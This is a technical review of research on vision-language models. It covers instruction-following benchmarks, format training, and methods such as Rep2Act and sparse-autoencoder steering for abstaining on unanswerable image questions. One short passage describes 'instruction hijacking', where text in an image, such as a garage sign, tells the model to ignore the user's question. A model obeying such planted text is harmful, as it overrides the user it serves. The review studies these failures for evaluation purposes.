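Instruction following means meeting a prompt's requirements for content, format and length, which is separate from answering correctly. If a user asks for the colour of a black car in one word, "Red" follows the instruction despite being false, and "The car in the photo is black" is true but too long. Training on images can make a language model worse at following such instructions, though training on a few thousand examples with explicit requirements restores much of this ability. Instruction following conflicts with truthfulness mainly when the instruction doesn't allow a truthful reply.

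### Testing whether a model does as asked

IFEval is a text-only test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages two kinds of accuracy on it, each in a strict and a loose version. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. If every prompt contains three instructions and a model follows each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, its instruction-level accuracy is 90% and its prompt-level accuracy is 73%.

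*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues) tests the same ability with images, using 400 pairs of an image and a prompt that combines several demands. In *MM-IFEngine*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that MIA-Bench prompts contain only 2.6 demands on average and that nearly all models score over 80%. Their own test, MM-IFEval, has 400 questions. Of these, 300 include written demands of 32 types, with about five per question. The other 100 depend more on the image, such as a question about which letters remain visible when the right half of a poster is covered.

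One question in MM-IFEval shows a photograph of a dog, asks what might have led to its behaviour, and adds eight demands. The reply must address a dog lover, use the second person and sound reassuring. It must have exactly three paragraphs, with the first in the present tense, the second in the past tense and the last summarising the argument. It must also use "sorry" at least twice and bold the first "aggressive behavior" in each paragraph. MM-IFEval checks such demands in three ways.

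| Demand | Check |
|---|---|
| Exactly three paragraphs | A program counts them |
| Present tense, then past tense | A language model judges the reply |
| A reassuring tone | A language model compares the reply with another that the same model wrote without this demand |

Programs can check only 10 of the 32 types. In the second method, the judge receives the demand and the reply, apparently without the image, so it can't detect a false statement about the dog. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) reports that MM-IFEval sometimes accepts replies that obey the text but contradict the image.

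The dog question also resembles one that MoHoBench treats as unanswerable, about why elephants are gathering near water. The words "might have" invite speculation, so a hedged answer would still be truthful. But a one-sentence reply that the photograph doesn't show the cause would fail most of MM-IFEval's checks, while MoHoBench would reward a very similar reply to the elephant question.

### Varied demands and terse replies

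Multitask data can help a model follow instructions because its datasets require different kinds of answer, such as a word, a caption or a region of the image, but the prompts have to specify which kind. If most datasets have one-word answers and the prompts don't mention length, the model learns to give short replies by default. Vision-Flan's first training stage had this effect. To prevent this, LLaVA-1.5 added a sentence to its short-answer prompts specifying "a single word or phrase".

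*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared text-only models trained on a full dataset with models trained on smaller subsets chosen for quality. The subsets improved performance on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set did best on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The paper suggests that instruction following depends more on covering many cases than on the quality of each example. That would explain why a large collection of image questions may not improve instruction following much if they all call for the same kind of answer.

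### What visual tuning does to the language model

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) measured how much of its ability to follow instructions a language model loses when it learns to use images. They built vision-language models on the LLaVA-1.5 design from two language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested them on nine text classification tasks. In one task, the model must decide whether a film review is positive, and the prompt states which label to output.

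| Version | Label for a positive review | Label for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative |
| Neutral | foo | bar |
| Unnatural | negative | positive |

A model that relies on habit can do well with the natural labels but not with the unnatural ones. The score also penalises extra words. If the correct output is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive", the scoring program ignores "the" and counts four words, one of them correct, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4.

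Both models scored lower on instruction following after training on LLaVA's GPT-4-written data, which contains no explicit instructions about output format. To test whether this was the cause, the team made two versions of 5,000 new examples from photographs, one with format instructions taken from IFEval and one without. They also made text-only copies of both versions, replacing each photograph with a caption. With or without images, models trained with the format instructions followed instructions better than those trained without them. The loss therefore comes at least partly from the lack of format instructions, not only from learning from images.

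Adding the 5,000 image examples with format demands to LLaVA's data raised F1 for both models, although these examples made up only about 3% of the mixture. In a checked sample of 100, only 83% of the answers followed the requested format, so the improvement didn't require flawless examples. General performance on LLaVA-Bench barely changed for the Llama 2 version (50.4% to 49.4%) and rose for the Llama 3.1 version (45.4% to 49.0%). A control that added the same number of examples without format demands would show how much of the F1 gain came from the demands.

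Shiono and colleagues conclude that the models trained only on LLaVA's data gave the right label in the wrong form. The recall figures support this for Llama 3.1. Its recall hardly changed with the extra data (66.9% to 67.4%), so most of the F1 gain must have come from dropping surplus words. But Llama 2's recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%. Picking one of the two labels at random would give about 50%, so without the extra data the Llama 2 model must often have chosen the wrong label. It may have kept to the usual meaning of "positive" even when the prompt reversed it.

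### Does text data bring the ability back?

Developers often mix text-only conversations into the image data to preserve language ability, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*. This seems to solve only part of the problem. In *OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), scores on text-only tests of human preference fell after visual tuning. Better text data restored those scores but did not improve answers about images as much. A model probably learns how to reply to a photograph mainly from examples that contain photographs.

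OmniAlign-V therefore provides training data with images. Its image filter, which Ding and colleagues later reused, selects pictures with rich content, since a picture of a single plain object gives little to ask about. Training on this data improved MIA-Bench scores. But these tests measure preference and instruction following, and a reply can score well on both while containing invented details.

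### Training on explicit demands

Ding and colleagues used a pipeline called MM-IFEngine to create both their training data and their test. It filters images, has a language model write suitable tasks, and adds between 3 and 12 demands to each task. It also removes demands that contradict the task. A large vision-language model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, then writes the answers, and the team kept those that scored at least 80% for obeying the demands. This produced a supervised training set of about 23,000 examples.

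The same answers serve as the preferred responses in a set of preference pairs for DPO. Qwen2-VL-7B generated the rejected responses from the same prompts with all the demands removed. The table shows how each kind of training affects that model and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B. Higher scores are better, and POPE is the only hallucination test in the table.

| Model and training | MM-IFEval, written demands | MM-IFEval, perception | MIA-Bench | IFEval | POPE |
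|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.9 | 21.0 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 87.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, supervised | 59.3 | 19.0 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 88.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, DPO | 58.7 | 21.0 | 90.0 | 69.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 42.7 | 40.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, supervised | 57.0 | 38.0 | 87.7 | 52.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, DPO | 55.2 | 43.0 | 88.1 | 59.7 | 85.7 |

Both kinds of training raised the scores on written demands by 12 to 15 points but changed the perception scores by three questions at most, so the models got better at following written instructions without getting noticeably better at reading the image. The gains on IFEval show that training on examples with images can improve instruction following in text too. Ding and colleagues don't list IFEval scores for the original language models, so it is unclear how much of this gain restores ability lost during earlier visual tuning.

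The training had little effect on hallucination as measured by POPE. Supervised training raised the score slightly, and DPO lowered it slightly. But supervised training lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on some other benchmarks. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, it fell from 86.7 to 81.8. Because POPE uses one-word answers, it can't measure whether the longer replies models learn to give from this data contain more false statements.

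The preference pairs might even encourage such statements, because the filter checked whether the preferred answers met the demands, not whether they were true. Any details the larger model invented would therefore count as preferred along with its style. Near-identical pairs, like the human corrections in RLHF-V, would avoid this because the two answers would differ only in whether they met the neglected demand.

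Ding and colleagues think DPO did better than supervised training because the rejected responses taught the models to respect the demands. Another of their experiments suggests this is only part of the reason. When they produced the rejected responses by removing the image and keeping all the demands, the average gain across the three instruction tests was still about two thirds as large (6.8 points against 10.1 for Qwen2-VL, and 7.3 against 11.6 for LLaVA-NeXT). Qwen2-VL may have ignored many of the demands even when it received them, but some of the benefit probably comes from learning to prefer the larger model's way of answering.

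### Broader preference data

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses human preferences to improve many abilities at once. Its dataset has 120,000 preference pairs from more than 50 annotators. The reward model writes a critique of each response before scoring it, so a developer can see whether the critique identifies a false statement or a missed demand. Training then weights each pair according to the reward, to make better use of the high-quality pairs. *MM-RLHF* reports significant and consistent improvements across 27 benchmarks in ten areas. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from a broad average improvement whether the model would choose a more obedient response or a more truthful one.

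Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, argue that preference training has focused on hallucination and neglected other parts of comprehension. They propose building preference pairs based on how well a response fulfils the instruction. This neglect might explain why RLAIF-V lowered question-answering scores, if the trained model stopped answering in the required format. Detecting this would require checking the format separately, because an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a badly formatted answer from a wrong one.

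### When the instruction leaves no room for the truth

A model can follow most instructions about tone, layout and length and still be truthful. Suppose a user asks, "In exactly three sentences, describe what the dog beside the car is doing", but there is no dog in the photograph. The model can use the three sentences to say that there is no dog and perhaps to describe what is beside the car.

Truthfulness and instruction following do conflict if the badge is hidden and the user asks, "Which company made the car? Reply with the name only." The model can only guess a name or break the format by admitting that it doesn't know. For a person reading the reply, breaking the format is clearly better. If a program enters the reply in a database, an unexpected sentence might cause an error, but a wrong name could do more harm because nobody would notice it. Whoever writes the prompt can avoid the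 problem by allowing a value such as "unknown".

Training data rarely seems to prepare a model to follow strict instructions while staying truthful about an image. MM-IFEngine removes demands that contradict the task, but it compares only text with text, so it would miss a demand to mention "aggressive behavior" when the dog in the photograph is asleep. False-premise data such as LRV-Instruction teaches the model to correct the user but seldom combines the correction with a strict format. Examples that pair a fixed format with an unanswerable question, and show "unknown" as the right value, would teach both skills together.

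Abstention training can also make a model less responsive to instructions. TIDE made a model far less sensitive to an instruction to answer directly. This is desirable when there is no visual evidence for an answer, but it would be unhelpful if a user wanted the model's best guess. A model that has learned one stock refusal might give it even when the user has asked for another language or a structured file. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests text-only models on a related problem, following instructions that go against the conventions of their training.

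Instructions in the image can conflict with instructions in the text, a problem that *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) puts in a separate category called "instruction hijacking". For example, a sign in a photo of a garage might tell the model to ignore the user's question. The model then has to decide whose instruction to follow, and neither careful perception nor a willingness to abstain will settle that.

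### Giving permission to abstain

If a prompt specifies only the question and the answer format, models tend to answer even when they shouldn't. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such prompts to ask nine vision-language models to name the dish in each of 2,424 photographs and to answer 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable. They counted a dish as beyond a model's ability if its top choice was wrong and ten attempts all failed. The five models with detailed results abstained on fewer than 1% of those dishes and on 11% to 25% of the unanswerable VizWiz questions. Because every prompt included the answer format, these figures don't show how often the models would abstain without it.

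The team then added an instruction that allowed abstention. On the dishes, the combined share of correct answers and justified abstentions rose from 17.1% to 27.2% for InternVL3.5, but fell from 43.2% to 40.0% for MiniCPM-V2.6. Changing only the wording of the instruction shifted this share by up to 9.3 points. Gemma-3 abstained at most once under each of four wordings. Permission to abstain therefore helps only if the model responds to it, which varies by model.

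A common method for reducing hallucination can cancel this permission. Visual contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a noisy copy, and favours words that the real image makes more likely. If the prompt allows abstention, the noisy copy usually makes the model even readier to abstain, so subtracting its prediction pushes abstention down. Zhang and colleagues propose a different score for each possible next token:

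$$s = g + \alpha\,(c-r)$$

Here $g$ is the token's log probability with the real image and the abstention instruction. The terms $c$ and $r$ leave out that instruction, and $c$ uses the real image while $r$ uses the noisy one. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. Because the instruction affects only $g$, changing $\alpha$ doesn't change the instruction's effect.

Suppose that, for the hidden badge, the first token of an abstention leads "Toyota" by 1 in $g$ but trails it by 2 in $c$ and by 1.5 in $r$. With $\alpha$ at 1, the new score puts abstention ahead by $1 + (-2+1.5) = 0.5$. If the instruction instead goes into both branches, as in the simplest combination of the two ideas, and abstention leads by 2.5 with the noisy image, contrastive decoding gives $2\times 1 - 2.5 = -0.5$, so the model names Toyota.

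This method changes decoding, the procedure for choosing each token, without changing the model's training. It needs access to the token probabilities and must make three predictions at each step. On VizWiz, it raised Qwen3-VL's abstention recall from 16% to 70%, but the figures imply that false abstentions rose from 0.3% to about 17% of answerable questions. With one point off for each wrong answer, the overall score improved only from −6.6 to −4.2, and for InternVL3.5 it didn't improve.

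Those comparisons include the benefit of the abstention instruction. When both methods used the same instruction on the dishes, the new method scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than ordinary decoding for four of the five models and 2.4 points lower for LLaVA-Mistral. For most of these models, whether and how the prompt invited abstention mattered at least as much as the decoding method.

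## Why do models answer questions that they can recognise as unanswerable?

A model may still reply "Toyota" when a user asks who made the car in the garage photograph, even though a suitcase hides the badge. If the user asks whether the photograph shows who made the car, the same model may well reply "No". *From Knowing to Abstaining* measures this gap on VAD-R, its set of paired questions about unedited photographs, and proposes a training method, Rep2Act, to close it. Rep2Act works well on VAD-R's test questions, but its decisions on two other benchmarks are little better than chance.

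### Answering and judging

The researchers gave eleven models the 300 test questions in two ways. The first prompt contained only the image and the question. The second began "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and asked for a yes or no. The table shows the average results and the results for some individual models.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable, answering directly | Answers answerable, answering directly | Flags unanswerable, when asked | Accepts answerable, when asked |
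|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7% | 100.0% | 49.7% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 100.0% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

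Some of the rates in the fourth column are high because the models tend to say "No" whether or not a question is answerable. Claude-Haiku-4.5 flagged nearly all the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini is a much better example of a model that can recognise unanswerable questions but answers them anyway. Qwen3.6-27B's result is partly circular, because the researchers used that model to decide which unanswerable questions to keep.

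When answering directly, the open models never abstained on an answerable question, but when asked to judge, they wrongly flagged 22.8% of the answerable questions. This suggests the two prompts differ mainly in how much doubt a model needs before it abstains. The open models' average rates as judges correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.5. If a model with that ability became stricter until it flagged only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, it would wrongly flag about 0.3% of the answerable ones, or less than one question in 150. So the direct answers are what we would expect from models that distinguish the questions equally well but need much stronger evidence to abstain.

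Suresh and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on MoHoBench. An instruction to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by 30 points when it came before the question and by 45 points when it came after. For InternVL3-8B, the instruction raised the rate more when it came before the question (39 points) than after (31 points). The images and questions were the same throughout, so the evidence cannot explain these differences.

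How often a model abstains also depends on the kind of question. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 67% of VAD-R's unanswerable questions about where something is, but on only 11% of those about how many objects there are. It is always easy to reply with a number, even when some of the objects are hidden.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* attributes these answers to training that overwhelmingly rewards giving an answer. This explanation fits the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe, but the paper's experiments don't test it. Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning would give more direct evidence.

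### What a probe finds inside the model

To check whether a model registers missing evidence even while it answers, the researchers looked at its hidden vectors, which each layer passes to the next. As in their shortcut audit, they took the vector at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for the answerable training questions and those for the unanswerable ones, and drew a line from the second average to the first. The position of a new question along this line is its score:

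$$z(x) = \frac{(h(x)-c)\cdot \hat d}{\sigma}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the question's hidden vector, $\hat d$ is the unit vector along the line, $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages, and $\sigma$ rescales the result. A positive score places the question on the answerable side. This is a linear probe because it only multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds the results.

The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. They took the direction from the judging prompt and applied it to vectors from direct answering. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC was 90.01% on 326 development questions, close to the 91.95% for the judging prompt. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 93.98%.

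An AUROC of 90% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.8 if the scores follow two normal curves of equal width. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked to judge the test questions, its judgements gave a $d'$ of about 1.4. The vectors therefore contain at least as much information about answerability as the model's stated judgements.

However, like the shortcut probes, this one was trained on labelled examples (1,226 of them). It shows that answerability can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it to choose a reply. The direction may also track something that merely accompanies missing evidence. In about half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions, the relevant detail is too small or too low in resolution, so the probe could partly be measuring object size. The shortcut audit rules out only cues that a probe could find in the question or the image alone. Testing this probe on small but legible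 details would help to show whether it is measuring size.

One of the researchers' experiments suggests that a stronger internal signal wouldn't be enough. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B so that its scores during direct answering matched those of the original model under the judging prompt. This raised the share of correct choices between answering and abstaining from 76.67% to 77.33%, a gain of two questions out of 300. The added loss moved the hidden vector along the probe's direction but didn't directly reward the model for abstaining.

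### How Rep2Act ties the answer to a decision

Rep2Act makes the model choose before it replies. The model first writes a decision token, "A" for answerable or "U" for unanswerable, then its reasoning, and then the answer. If $b$ is the decision, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the probability of the whole output for image $v$ and question $x$ is

$$\pi_\theta(b,r,a\mid v,x) = \pi_\theta(b\mid v,x)\;\pi_\theta(r\mid b,v,x)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid b,r,v,x)$$

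Training has two stages. A small classifier first learns to predict the decision from the hidden vectors of the later layers, while the model stays fixed. Then LoRA training adjusts the model and classifier together, using the ordinary supervised loss, the classifier's loss and two others.

The margin loss acts on the decision token. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_U$ be the model's raw scores for the two tokens, before it converts them into probabilities. With $s$ equal to 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, the loss is

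$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - s\,(\ell_A-\ell_U)\big)$$

and the researchers set $\gamma$ to 1. Suppose that the badge is hidden and the model scores "A" at 2.0 and "U" at 1.4. The loss is then $1+0.6=1.6$. It falls to zero only when "U" leads by at least 1, so training continues even after the model has begun to pick the right token by a narrow margin.

A correct decision doesn't guarantee a matching reply, since the model could write "U" and still name Toyota. The route-contrastive loss therefore compares the same reference text after the right decision token and after the wrong one:

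$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = \max(0,\ \delta-g), \qquad g=\tfrac12\big[N_r(\bar b)-N_r(b)\big]+\tfrac12\big[N_a(\bar b)-N_a(b)\big]$$

$N_r$ and $N_a$ are the average losses per token on the reference reasoning and the reference answer, $b$ is the right decision, $\bar b$ is the wrong one, and $\delta$ is 0.1. Suppose the reasoning "A suitcase covers the badge" has an average loss of 0.80 after "U" and 0.84 after "A", and the answer has average losses of 0.50 and 0.58 in the same two cases. Then $g$ is 0.06 and the loss is 0.04. To remove this loss, the model has to make the text depend more on the decision.

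When someone uses the finished model, the program takes a weighted average of the classifier's probability and the probability from the token scores for each decision, then inserts the decision with the higher average. The 3-billion-parameter version weights the two equally, while the 7-billion-parameter version gives the classifier 15% of the weight.

### How much the decision helps

The next table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The last column is the share of all 300 test questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining, whether or not its answer was right.

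| Training | Answers answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 13.3% | 56.67% |
| Supervised, short responses | 98.0% | 28.0% | 63.00% |
| Supervised, reasoning and then a short response | 81.3% | 73.3% | 77.33% |
| Supervised, detailed responses without reasoning | 92.0% | 63.3% | 77.67% |
| Rep2Act | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.33% |

Adding reasoning to the short responses raised abstention recall from 28% to 73%, but $d'$ stayed at about 1.5. The reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to abstain without helping it distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Rep2Act improved that distinction too, with a $d'$ of about 2.2, but it still withheld answers to 20 of the 150 answerable questions, whereas the original model withheld none.

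Supervised training with a decision token but without the special losses reached 76.67%, so the token alone gives no advantage over a detailed response. In a separate ablation that kept the classifier, the model chose correctly 73.00% of the time with neither loss, 78.33% with the margin loss and 78.00% with the route-contrastive loss. The margin loss alone also reduced how often the reply matched the decision, from 95.67% to 89.00%. With both losses, the match rose to 99.33%, which may explain why combining them gained more than the sum of their separate gains.

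These figures may be slightly inflated. The researchers' sweep over loss weights contains exactly the same scores as their test results, which suggests that they tried the weights on the test questions. But the neighbouring weights for the route-contrastive loss scored 85.00% and 85.33%, so the choice of weight can't account for much of the gain.

LVLM-LP is a much simpler method and a stronger competitor to Rep2Act. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, on the scores that the model gives to every possible first token. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LVLM-LP classified 87.33% of the questions correctly, against 88.33% for Rep2Act, but its AUROC was higher (95.82% against 93.82%). On the smaller model, Rep2Act classified 87.33% correctly, against 80.67% for LVLM-LP.

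LVLM-LP is weaker at explaining why it abstains. When it predicts that a question is unanswerable, it starts the reply with a fixed apology, and the model then generates a reason. On the smaller model, only 26% of its replies were fully correct, including the reason for abstaining, compared with 30% for the original model. In one example, the question is what number appears on a distant billboard. LVLM-LP wrongly replies that there is no billboard, while Rep2Act replies that the billboard is too far away and out of focus to read.

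Rep2Act had little effect on ordinary questions. The smaller model's POPE score fell from 86.04 to 85.85, and the larger one's from 86.60 to 86.11.

### Does the skill carry over?

TUBench and UNK-VQA contain kinds of unanswerable questions that Rep2Act did not train on. TUBench's questions are about screenshots of code, geometry problems, tables and photographs. UNK-VQA consists of ordinary photographs and questions that have been altered, for example by masking an object or replacing a word.

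The 3-billion-parameter Rep2Act correctly classified 54.21% of TUBench's questions as answerable or unanswerable, while calling every question answerable would give 51.1%. On the part of UNK-VQA that the researchers used, it classified 55.37% correctly, while calling every question unanswerable would give 53.8%. The AUROC was about 57% on both, far below the 93% on VAD-R. These results don't support the conclusion in *From Knowing to Abstaining* that Rep2Act "generalizes effectively".

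The claim rests largely on TUBench's official protocol, which uses a different prompt for each subset and scores F1 on the unanswerable questions. Rep2Act's average F1 was 53.3%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-4o and 53.5% for GPT-4o mini. But a model that called every question unanswerable would average about 65%, higher than any model in the comparison. A rise in F1 may therefore show only that a model abstains more, so accuracy is more informative here.

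| TUBench subset | F1, original model | F1, Rep2Act | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.0% | 42.1% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| Photographs | 69.1% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 68.2% |
| Geometry | 23.2% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 60.2% |
| Tables | 19.0% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| Average | 29.6% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 64.9% |

Nearly three quarters of the average gain in accuracy comes from the tables, where a blanked-out cell reveals the label. Rep2Act may simply have learned to abstain when it detects blank or unreadable areas. Without the tables, the average gain is about two points. Accuracy fell on the photographs, which should be closest to Rep2Act's training data.

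The weak transfer could be due to a difference in what the two tests count as unanswerable. In a sample of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions, only 22.6% have that label because the image lacks something important. Others are hard to understand (34.9%), need higher-level knowledge (23.4%) or have several plausible answers (19.2%). VAD-R is almost entirely about details that the photograph doesn't show clearly, and fewer than 2% of its unanswerable questions need outside knowledge. A model that learned VAD-R's rule perfectly might therefore still disagree with many of UNK-VQA's labels. Shortcuts in the tests can't explain the weak transfer, because they would make a test easier for a model that noticed them.

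*Semantic Flip* (2026) reports better transfer from training a small classifier to decide whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B should answer, while leaving the model itself unchanged. The method makes unanswerable examples from answerable questions about videos, either by rewriting the question or by erasing the object it refers to from every frame. The rewritten questions cover three categories of AbstainEQA, a test for assistants that answer questions about a building they have seen. On the two categories left out of training, the classifier flagged 89% and 68% of the unanswerable questions.

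But it also flagged 48% of the answerable ones, so its recall of 68% is only 20 points higher than its false alarm rate. Each of the two categories has fewer than 40 questions. The overall F1 was 0.711, and flagging every question would score 0.667. The method did far better on the paper's second benchmark, with an F1 of 0.956, but a language model drafted the unanswerable questions there. Some of them, such as one about the temperature of a laboratory, can be recognised as unanswerable without seeing the video.

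### When the usual warning signs fail

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* tests whether any readily available signal can identify the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, even with training on that benchmark. The researchers kept InstructBLIP frozen and used 10,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. They trained the probes on 7,000 questions and tested them on 2,000.

| Signal | AUROC |
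|---|---|
| Match between image and question, scored by CLIP | 0.543 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.539 |
| Seven signals combined | 0.530 |
| Vectors from the connector | 0.521 |
| Vectors representing the question | 0.511 |
| Whether a detector finds the objects in the question | 0.506 |
| Drop in confidence after hiding the relevant region | 0.500 |

CLIP is a separate model that scores how well a text fits an image. Its small lead over confidence could easily be due to chance. A more flexible probe reached an AUROC of 0.77 on its training questions but only 0.51 on the test questions, so it had memorised examples without learning a general rule. If a developer wanted at most 30% of the answered questions to be unanswerable, a model using the confidence signal could answer fewer than 3% of the questions.

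The researchers covered the part of the image that the question was about with a flat colour, then measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random region of the same size. The model was clearly using the relevant part of the image, but the size of the fall did not indicate whether the question had an answer.

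In the garage photograph, painting over the car would lower a model's confidence in "Toyota" whether the badge was visible or hidden, because the guess may depend on the car's shape and headlights. A model can therefore rely on what it sees without seeing enough to answer the question. One weakness of the test is that the program found a usable region for only 54.7% of the questions. The rest received a score of zero and stayed in the results.

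These results seem to contradict the AUROC of 90% on VAD-R, but the studies used different models and different unanswerable questions. The probes here also read the connector and question vectors of InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, instead of the later layers of the language model, where VAD-R's signal was strongest. Training and testing the VAD-R probe on UNK-VQA, using Qwen2.5-VL's later layers, would show how much each difference matters.

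The InstructBLIP study also weakens the explanation that Rep2Act failed on UNK-VQA only because it had learned a different definition of unanswerable. The study's probes were trained on UNK-VQA's own labels and still did badly, even on questions where the image lacks something important. Either the signals the probes used miss what makes a question unanswerable, or many of the labels are hard to defend. Having people judge the same questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

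### Steering a model towards abstention

Probes only read the hidden vectors. Changing the vectors and watching the replies is a better test of whether a signal affects behaviour. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat h = \sum_j a_j d_j + b_0$$

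Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, $a_j$ is how active it is, and $b_0$ is a constant vector. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one input. The dictionary for LLaVA-1.6-7B has 32,768 features per layer.

To find features linked to abstention, the team made 20,000 unanswerable multiple-choice questions from GQA, using mismatched images, absent objects, false premises and missing answer options, and added 5,000 answerable questions. They kept only the cases in which the model correctly abstained or answered, and looked for features that were much more active in one group than the other. One feature at layer 24 separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

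The team removed the model's mistakes from the comparison, so the feature separates questions that the model was about to refuse from questions that it was about to answer. This excluded the cases that matter most here, where a model answers despite missing evidence.

Steering adds the three strongest abstention features and subtracts the three strongest features linked to answering:

$$\tilde h = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

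The vectors $v_A$ and $v_C$ are the sums of those features' directions, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the activity of the abstention features. The formula gives $g = 0.88$ when that activity equals the average for refused questions and $g = 0.12$ when it equals the average for answered questions. Steering therefore mostly amplifies an existing tendency to abstain and does little when the model guesses confidently without activating those features.

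The table gives results on UNK-VQA in a multiple-choice format with an "Unanswerable" option. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either of them is low.

| Method | Correct on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Rejecting answers that the model doubts on a second look | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
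| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |
| Steering without the dictionary | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Steering randomly chosen features gave 35.6%, almost the same as no steering, so the selected features do influence the choice. But adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option did nearly as well at its best setting. Picking that setting afterwards favours this baseline a little, and the team's chosen setting gave 36.3%. Still, the 95% confidence interval for Dr. No is 38.0% to 39.5%, so its lead over the two simpler interventions is too small to rely on.

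On MM-UPD, a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly and abstains on the unanswerable version. Steering raised the average score from 38.4% to 44.4%, but rejecting the model's low-probability answers raised it to 48.1%. Steering did best when the image didn't match the question, scoring 57.6% against 54.9% for the best rejection method. When the correct option was missing from the list, steering scored 30.2%, against 41.3% for rejection. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal governs abstention.

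Suresh and colleagues also steered models along the difference between the average vector for questions a model had refused and the average for questions it had answered. They computed this direction from prompts with no added instruction. Steering with it increased refusals under other prompts too, but by less than post-training did. They point out that such an experiment shows that a direction can change the reply, but not that the model normally uses it to judge whether a question has an answer.

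### What to change in training

If a model can already tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones but its threshold for abstaining is too high, more examples of missing evidence may be less useful than a direct penalty for the wrong decision, such as Rep2Act's margin loss. The results for LVLM-LP suggest comparing this approach with a lightweight classifier on the unchanged model before doing more training. If the classifier decides when to abstain equally well, the reason to train is to make the model's explanation true, which requires training examples that specify what is missing instead of repeating one apology.

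Training also needs several kinds of unanswerable question, with at least one kind held back for testing. A good result on held-out questions from the same source as the training questions, like Rep2Act's 86.33%, is weak evidence that a model will do well on questions about code or altered photographs.

Rewarding a model for depending on the image won't teach it when to abstain. Image comparisons like those in MFPO should help a model identify a car's maker when the badge is visible, but when the badge is hidden, a guess based on the headlights also depends on the image. To discourage that guess, the training data has to pair the photograph with the reply that the maker isn't visible.

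Rep2Act estimates the probability that a question is answerable, and users could also set their own threshold on it, as they can with the confidence levels of Cheng and colleagues. This works only where the probabilities are reliably higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. On TUBench and UNK-VQA, where the AUROC is 57%, a stricter threshold would add needless abstentions almost as fast as justified ones.
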